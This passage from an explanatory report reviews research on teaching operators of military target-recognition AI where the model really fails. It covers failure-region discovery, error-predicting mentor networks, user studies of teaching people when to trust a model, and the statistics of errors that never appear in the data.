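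The airline pilots are the best evidence against the idea that practice with one kind of failure prepares operators for another. Many had trouble even with emergencies they had practised when the circumstances changed. So covering every type of error is not enough if the examples of each type all look alike. A trainee whose scripted misses were always distant or half-hidden tanks may not think to look for a truck in the open that the system has failed to mark.

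A checking habit may also weaken when checking takes more work. In the experiment with 18 commission errors, students verified simple diagnoses almost completely but were less thorough with the most complex ones, which they had to verify by operating a control and watching what happened. An operator who has to turn a sensor or ask for another aircraft's view before judging a box might also check less thoroughly.

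Even an operator who checks diligently has limited time. With recogniser B, from the earlier invented example, an operator with time for only 40 checks would catch about 22 errors by checking the unfamiliar scenes but only about 6 by checking at random. Practice with randomly placed failures could train the operator to make all 40 checks, but it would not teach them which scenes are unfamiliar to the network.

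## Can trainers use a model's own errors instead of invented ones?

Trainers can run a network on images whose contents they already know to find out which scenes it handles badly. They can then build exercises from its real mistakes instead of invented ones.

### From recorded errors to lessons

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the recogniser on labelled images from outside its training data. A network usually does better on images it trained on, so testing on those would hide errors.
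2. Save every miss, false alarm and wrong label, along with its confidence score and whatever is known about the place, weather, sensor and viewing angle.
3. Sort the errors into failure regions. A failure region is a describable group of inputs on which the model errs much more often than its average.
4. Describe each region in words that an operator can apply in the field, such as "vehicles parked against a wall".
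5. Choose teaching cases from each region, including some that the model got right, so that trainees don't learn to reject everything there.
6. Test the trainees on images they have not seen, from inside and outside the regions.

Not every group of errors deserves a lesson. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest two measures for deciding. They studied large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots, but the measures suit any model:

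coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group with high coverage accounts for many of the mistakes, and a group with a high error ratio is one where a warning is usually worth heeding. The two invented recognisers from earlier, which each made 30 errors in 200 detections, show the difference:

| Group of scenes | Coverage | Error ratio |
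| --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser A, familiar | 24/30 = 80% | 24/136 = 0.18 |
| Recogniser A, unfamiliar | 6/30 = 20% | 6/34 = 0.18 |
| Recogniser B, familiar | 8/30 = 27% | 8/152 = 0.05 |
| Recogniser B, unfamiliar | 22/30 = 73% | 22/18 = 1.22 |

Stringham and colleagues set their own threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. By that standard, B has one region worth teaching and A has none.

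Real models can be closer to A than a trainer would like. On 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each required, GPT-4o had only one group above the threshold, and it covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. Sorting the problems differently might have captured more of the errors, but trainers may also have less to teach about a better model.

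Some regions will also be flukes. Suppose recogniser A is wrong 15% of the time everywhere, and a program sorts its detections into groups of ten. Each group has about a 1% chance of containing five or more errors, so a search through 300 groups would turn up about three that look like serious weaknesses but are due to chance. Trainers should confirm each region on fresh images before teaching it.

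Operators may need training on a model's known errors because developers can't always fix them easily. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that nobody can patch a neural network the way programmers patch ordinary software. Practitioners in one interview study said that fixing one problem often made the model fail somewhere else. The extra training images needed for a fix can also be expensive or hard to get, which must be especially true for images of enemy vehicles.

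### How can a program find failure regions?

A person can sort a few hundred errors by eye, but a large collection needs a program. In one approach, described in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) started with a label such as "fly" and used an image generator to make realistic pictures of flies. They ran the pictures through the classifier ResNet-50 and kept its serious mistakes, excluding confusions between closely related things.

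A captioning program then described the misclassified pictures. One caption mentioned a fly in focus on a yellow flower against a green background. The researchers treated each caption as a hypothesis, generating new pictures from it and measuring whether the classifier failed more often on them than on ordinary pictures of flies. Then they tried shorter captions to find out which detail mattered.

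| Generated pictures | Any serious error | One particular error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (labelled a bee) |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (labelled a bee) |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (labelled a chain-link fence) |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (labelled a chain-link fence) |

These are shortcuts like gravel under a tank, and the program found them without anyone having suspected flowers or nets. Wiles and colleagues found similar failures in real photographs from an image search. A flower made the bee error about 500 times as likely, but the classifier still avoided serious errors on about 96% of flies on flowers, so someone who learned to distrust its labels for those images would mostly be distrusting correct ones.

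For thermal or radar images, a trainer would need a generator that faithfully reproduces what the sensor produces. Otherwise, some of the model's errors would come from flaws in the generated images.

Another approach starts with existing images and searches for sentences that describe the visual conditions in which a recogniser underperforms, such as bad visibility or objects missing from its training data. *What could go wrong?* (2024) does this with a model that places pictures and sentences in a shared space, where a picture lies close to sentences that fit it.

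Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, use a similar space to find the regions and then have an LLM describe them. In their example, the region contains photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then searched outside the region for a picture that closely matched this description, and found a busy city street at night. After two rounds of such corrections, the description specified an uncongested highway.

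That fix is clever, but it can only use information in the captions. If no caption records how wet the ground was, a description is unlikely to mention wet ground.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how accurate the regions are by simulating an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses, then comparing the regions their method found with the true ones. They used the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. On road photographs, their method scored 0.02 and three others scored between 0.01 and 0.05. In a separate test with a real detector, advice based on their method's regions still led to slightly fewer errors than advice from the other methods, so a region can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe where the model fails.

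Stringham and colleagues instead scored how closely each program's descriptions matched groups of questions on which LLMs were known to do badly, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). An LLM given all the mistakes and asked what they had in common often scored close to 4, while the method of Mozannar and colleagues never scored above 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important and could mislead a learner.

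### One network that predicts another's errors

Han and Zhang train a second network, the mentor, to predict when the network under study, the mentee, will be wrong, without using a verbal description. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee and learns both to imitate the probabilities that the mentee gives each class and to predict whether the mentee's label is correct. Han and Zhang trained each mentor on 70% of the images and tested it on the rest.

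They compared training errors from three sources: ordinary images; images with noise, blur, spatter or extra colour; and images altered very slightly to fool the mentee. Mentors trained on the images made to fool the mentee predicted errors best overall, including errors on the other two kinds of image. A mentor trained on one network's mistakes could also predict another's.

Sorting footage may be the most practical use of a mentor for trainers. Labelling images is slow, and a mentor could pick out the scenes most likely to contain an error so that people label those first. The trainer would still have to work out why a scene was difficult and what lesson to draw from it.

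It also isn't clear that a mentor would help in new terrain. Han and Zhang's altered conditions were mostly mild digital distortions of familiar pictures, a much smaller change than moving from bare soil to a factory district. A mentor is a trained network too, so it could fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the recogniser it monitors.

### Can people learn where a model fails?

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught people about an AI that answered questions from passages of text. For each question, participants could write their own answer or hand the question to the AI without seeing its answer. The AI was simulated, and it was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

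The 150 online participants were split into three groups of 50. The first group worked through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the typical words of the topic, then wrote down a lesson in their own words. They could reread these lessons during the 15-question test. The second group saw 18 examples with important words highlighted but got less help finding what the examples had in common. The third group had no teaching but could see the AI's answer during the test, which gave them an advantage.

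Only 25 of the 50 people in the first group wrote the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the highlighting group. Some of the others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians. Overall, the first group scored 58.2 out of 100 and the untaught group 57.6, so the teaching roughly made up for not seeing the AI's answers. People in the first group who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5.

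The lessons may not account for all of that nine-point gap, since more attentive people would probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. The more useful result for trainers is that half the learners missed a very simple rule. Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI because they found that a real model had only a few small regions of error.

### Traffic lights in blurred photographs

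The 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues used a real object detector and gave people the descriptions instead of asking them to work out their own. Participants decided whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, and they could see the detector's answer, its box and its confidence score.

The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task with and without the detector. They used these results to calculate ten regions in which people should have relied on the detector more or less than they did. Each lesson began with one photograph from a region. The participant answered, learned whether they and the detector were right, read a description of the region with advice on whether to use the detector there, and could browse more examples. At the end, participants repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

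About 50 people took part in each version of the study, and each judged 20 photographs per condition:

| Condition | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the detector, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the detector, after the lessons | 82.6% |
| The same, after simpler lessons with examples and feedback only | 80.4% |
| People with advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% |
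| People with lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or a little over half a standard deviation. The evidence is moderate, with p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had taken the lessons also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. Everyone had read a card listing the detector's accuracy in various conditions, such as 62% with one to four traffic lights, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from the card.

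The evidence that the descriptions caused the gain is weaker. The simpler lessons, which used regions from a different program and no descriptions, did not produce a statistically significant improvement, but the full lessons beat them by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Ordinary practice with feedback on real errors may account for much of the gain. If so, instructors could get much of the benefit with far less preparation.

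The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. The researchers point out that the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and that its explanations sometimes contained signs of uncertainty.

### Warnings beside the picture

Cabrera and colleagues showed the warning on screen when it applied. Their 225 online participants judged hotel reviews as real or fake, classified satellite pictures, or identified birds. For each task, one group worked without an AI, one saw the AI's answers, and one saw its answers plus a short note whenever the item was of a type the AI handled poorly. The note might say that the AI confused these two classes 80% of the time.

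The AI was a script that imitated failure regions. Each person saw 30 items. Twenty came from the general collection, and the AI got 19 of those right. Five came from one weak group, where it got two right, and five came from another, where it got one right. The weak groups were plausible, such as reviews under 50 words or pairs of similar woodpeckers.

People who had the AI and the notes beat people with no AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews (95% interval 6 to 22) and 8 points on birds (0 to 16). There was no significant difference on satellite pictures, which people already classified with about 90% accuracy. The more relevant comparison is between people who saw the AI with the notes and people who saw it without them, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest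 benefit.

The notes clearly helped people tell apart one pair of woodpecker species. People could do this on their own, did worse when the AI gave them wrong answers, and recovered when a note warned them. With short reviews, the notes made no difference, apparently because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still couldn't tell a real review from a fake one. An operator looking at a truck in a radar image might likewise know that the AI is probably wrong but be unable to identify the truck. Unlike the participants, the operator can hold fire or ask for another view.

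The notes also seemed to make people rely on the AI more when no note appeared. That was sensible in this experiment because the AI was 95% accurate in those cases, but it would be less so if the list of weak groups were incomplete.

### When people apply a lesson in the wrong place

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed. Poor descriptions were one likely cause, but they also suspected a problem with how success was measured. Someone who correctly judges that the AI will get a question wrong may still have no better answer, and then knowing the model's weaknesses won't raise their score.

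The researchers repeated the exam-question study with 20 people and a different measure. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, read the earlier study's descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, then judged the same questions again. This time the descriptions seemed to help. Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the AI would be wrong, and the average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained about 20 percentage points, and the others about 11.

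The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject of the questions | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Almost all the subjects in which people improved were named in the descriptions. Where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't apply. An operator could make the same mistake. Someone who learns that a recogniser often errs "near buildings" has to decide whether a ruined wall or a row of shipping containers counts as a building. If they decide wrongly, they may be more confident in a bad judgment than before the lesson.

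The study was small and had no untaught group for comparison. Results also improved on questions that matched none of the descriptions, from 0% to 63%, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and friends of those students. The researchers had stopped recruiting online after a trial in which they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task.

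An instructor on a military course who scores only trainees' final decisions could miss that they have learned where the recogniser is weak. If the instructor scores only their predictions, trainees could pass even though they act on labels they know are doubtful. In the 2021 experiment, even people who had written the right lessons often didn't follow them.

### Errors from live exercises

The US Army has already carried errors from live exercises into a virtual one, though for research rather than as a training course. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a programme at the Army's Armaments Center that studied soldiers' trust in armed drones and four-legged robots. The programme collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event, from table-top war games to live fire.

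The researchers spent a month with soldiers who were learning to use the systems and then used them in mock battles. They recorded what happened with body cameras, microphones and tripod cameras. They then built a virtual environment that included the difficulties and errors of both operators and machines from the table-top and live exercises, and 26 soldiers used it.

Mezzacappa and colleagues do not list the errors or say whether any came from a target recogniser. They also don't compare these errors with invented ones, so the programme shows that the transfer is practical but not that it trains people better. They had many equipment failures to draw on. One live-fire event ended after all three drones broke, and the robot malfunctioned before two of the six soldiers could finish a round of practice.

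Recorded errors are hard to use in a simulator because a video cannot change when a trainee turns the sight or flies closer, and the recording contains no boxes for views that nobody filmed. Trainers could instead run the real recogniser on the simulator's images, but these differ from real sensor images, so the recogniser might make errors that it would never make in the field. A compromise would be to measure how often and for how long the model fails in each condition, then script invented errors with the same pattern, much as Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their error model to recorded driving data.

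### Handlers who try to break the system

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes involving operators much earlier. Wood compares military AI to a combat dog, whose behaviour nobody can fully explain but whose handler learns when it is likely to misbehave. On this view, soldiers should be present while developers train the system, see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After a deployment, they should help diagnose failures and have some say in how developers retrain the system.

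The strongest part of the proposal is access to the training data, which could help operators predict errors caused by the background. Trying to break the system would also produce errors missing from existing recordings, and it would let each handler see the system fail for the first time well before combat.

Wood's claim that familiarity gives handlers reliable gut feelings is weaker, and the paper offers no experiment on recognisers to support it. Participants in Glasgow and colleagues' study gained little from a short session of practice with feedback. Handlers would have months instead of minutes, which could change the result. But a handler can learn to tell from a dog's posture that something is wrong, while a recogniser's display may look the same whether the label is right or wrong. Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits, including that a fault in one AI system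 can spread to many weapons at once.

Another practical difficulty is that one recogniser may serve thousands of operators, and only a few of them can sit with the developers. The rest would have to learn from what those few found, which brings back the problem of writing descriptions that people apply correctly.

### What recorded errors leave out

A trainer can only collect failures that occur in the data. Stringham and colleagues note this limit in their own procedure, where no later step can reveal or teach a failure missing from the dataset. Even if the dataset is large, the absence of a failure is weaker evidence than it might seem that the model won't fail that way.

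Suppose a recogniser never makes some particular error in n independent scenes. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 scenes and no failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A unit whose recogniser processes 500 scenes a day could then see the failure once every two days on average.

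The 0.1% limit holds only if the images are independent. If the 3,000 images are video frames from 30 short clips, the trainer may have only 30 independent scenes, and the limit is then about 10%.

Even with 3,000 truly independent scenes, the limit applies only to more scenes of the same kind, not to a different region, season or sensor. Any test on familiar scenes would have given little warning that the radar networks would fail when the scene changed.

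A list of failure regions also goes out of date when developers retrain the model. If they add pictures of stubble fields to the training data, the network may stop mistaking haystacks for tanks, and operators who learned to doubt its labels there will check them unnecessarily. New weaknesses may also appear elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis for every update and giving users the new descriptions, much of which a program can do quickly. Getting operators to unlearn the old list will probably take longer, and none of these experiments tried it. At a minimum, each lesson should name the version of the model it describes.

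Security is another reason for care, because an enemy who obtained an accurate list of the conditions in which a recogniser misses vehicles could use it to choose where to park its own.

### A mixed syllabus

Recorded and invented errors have different gaps, so a course should probably use both. Recorded errors would teach trainees the conditions in which the model is known to be weak. They would see its real output on real images, including its correct answers, and learn a short list of places to check first. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions of a model's weaknesses simple and covering only those that are common or have serious consequences.

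Scripts would cover failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A recogniser might almost never label an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, but operators should practise catching that error even if no recording contains it. Scripts would also be the easiest way to rehearse an adversarial pattern that no opponent has used yet.

The course would also need some unannounced errors, including some in scenes the network normally handles well. People in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues seemed to rely more on the AI where no warning appeared, and a trainee who has learned a list of weak conditions may do the same in conditions not on the list. With recogniser B, an operator who checked only unfamiliar scenes would miss the 8 of its 30 errors that occur in familiar ones.

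Researchers have tested parts of this plan separately. Teaching people where a model really fails improved their accuracy with traffic lights, but not with exam questions. Designed failures made engineering students check a spacecraft's aid more carefully, and unpredictable practice helped airline pilots handle a new combination of familiar problems. None of these experiments combined the three elements or used soldiers with a target recogniser. Among the picture-based teaching experiments, only the traffic-light study used errors from a trained network, and it tested people straight after the lessons.

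Adding errors to keep trainees alert could mislead them about where the model fails. Suppose a course shows recogniser B's 22 real errors in unfamiliar scenes and 8 in familiar ones, then adds 20 unannounced errors in familiar scenes. Trainees would see 28 errors in familiar scenes and 22 in unfamiliar ones. They could conclude that the model makes fewer of its errors in unfamiliar scenes, when it actually makes almost three-quarters of them there.

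Using only a few unannounced errors would limit the distortion. After each exercise, the instructor could also tell trainees which errors the model made and which someone added. Trainees would then have a reason to check everywhere and a more accurate idea of where to check first.
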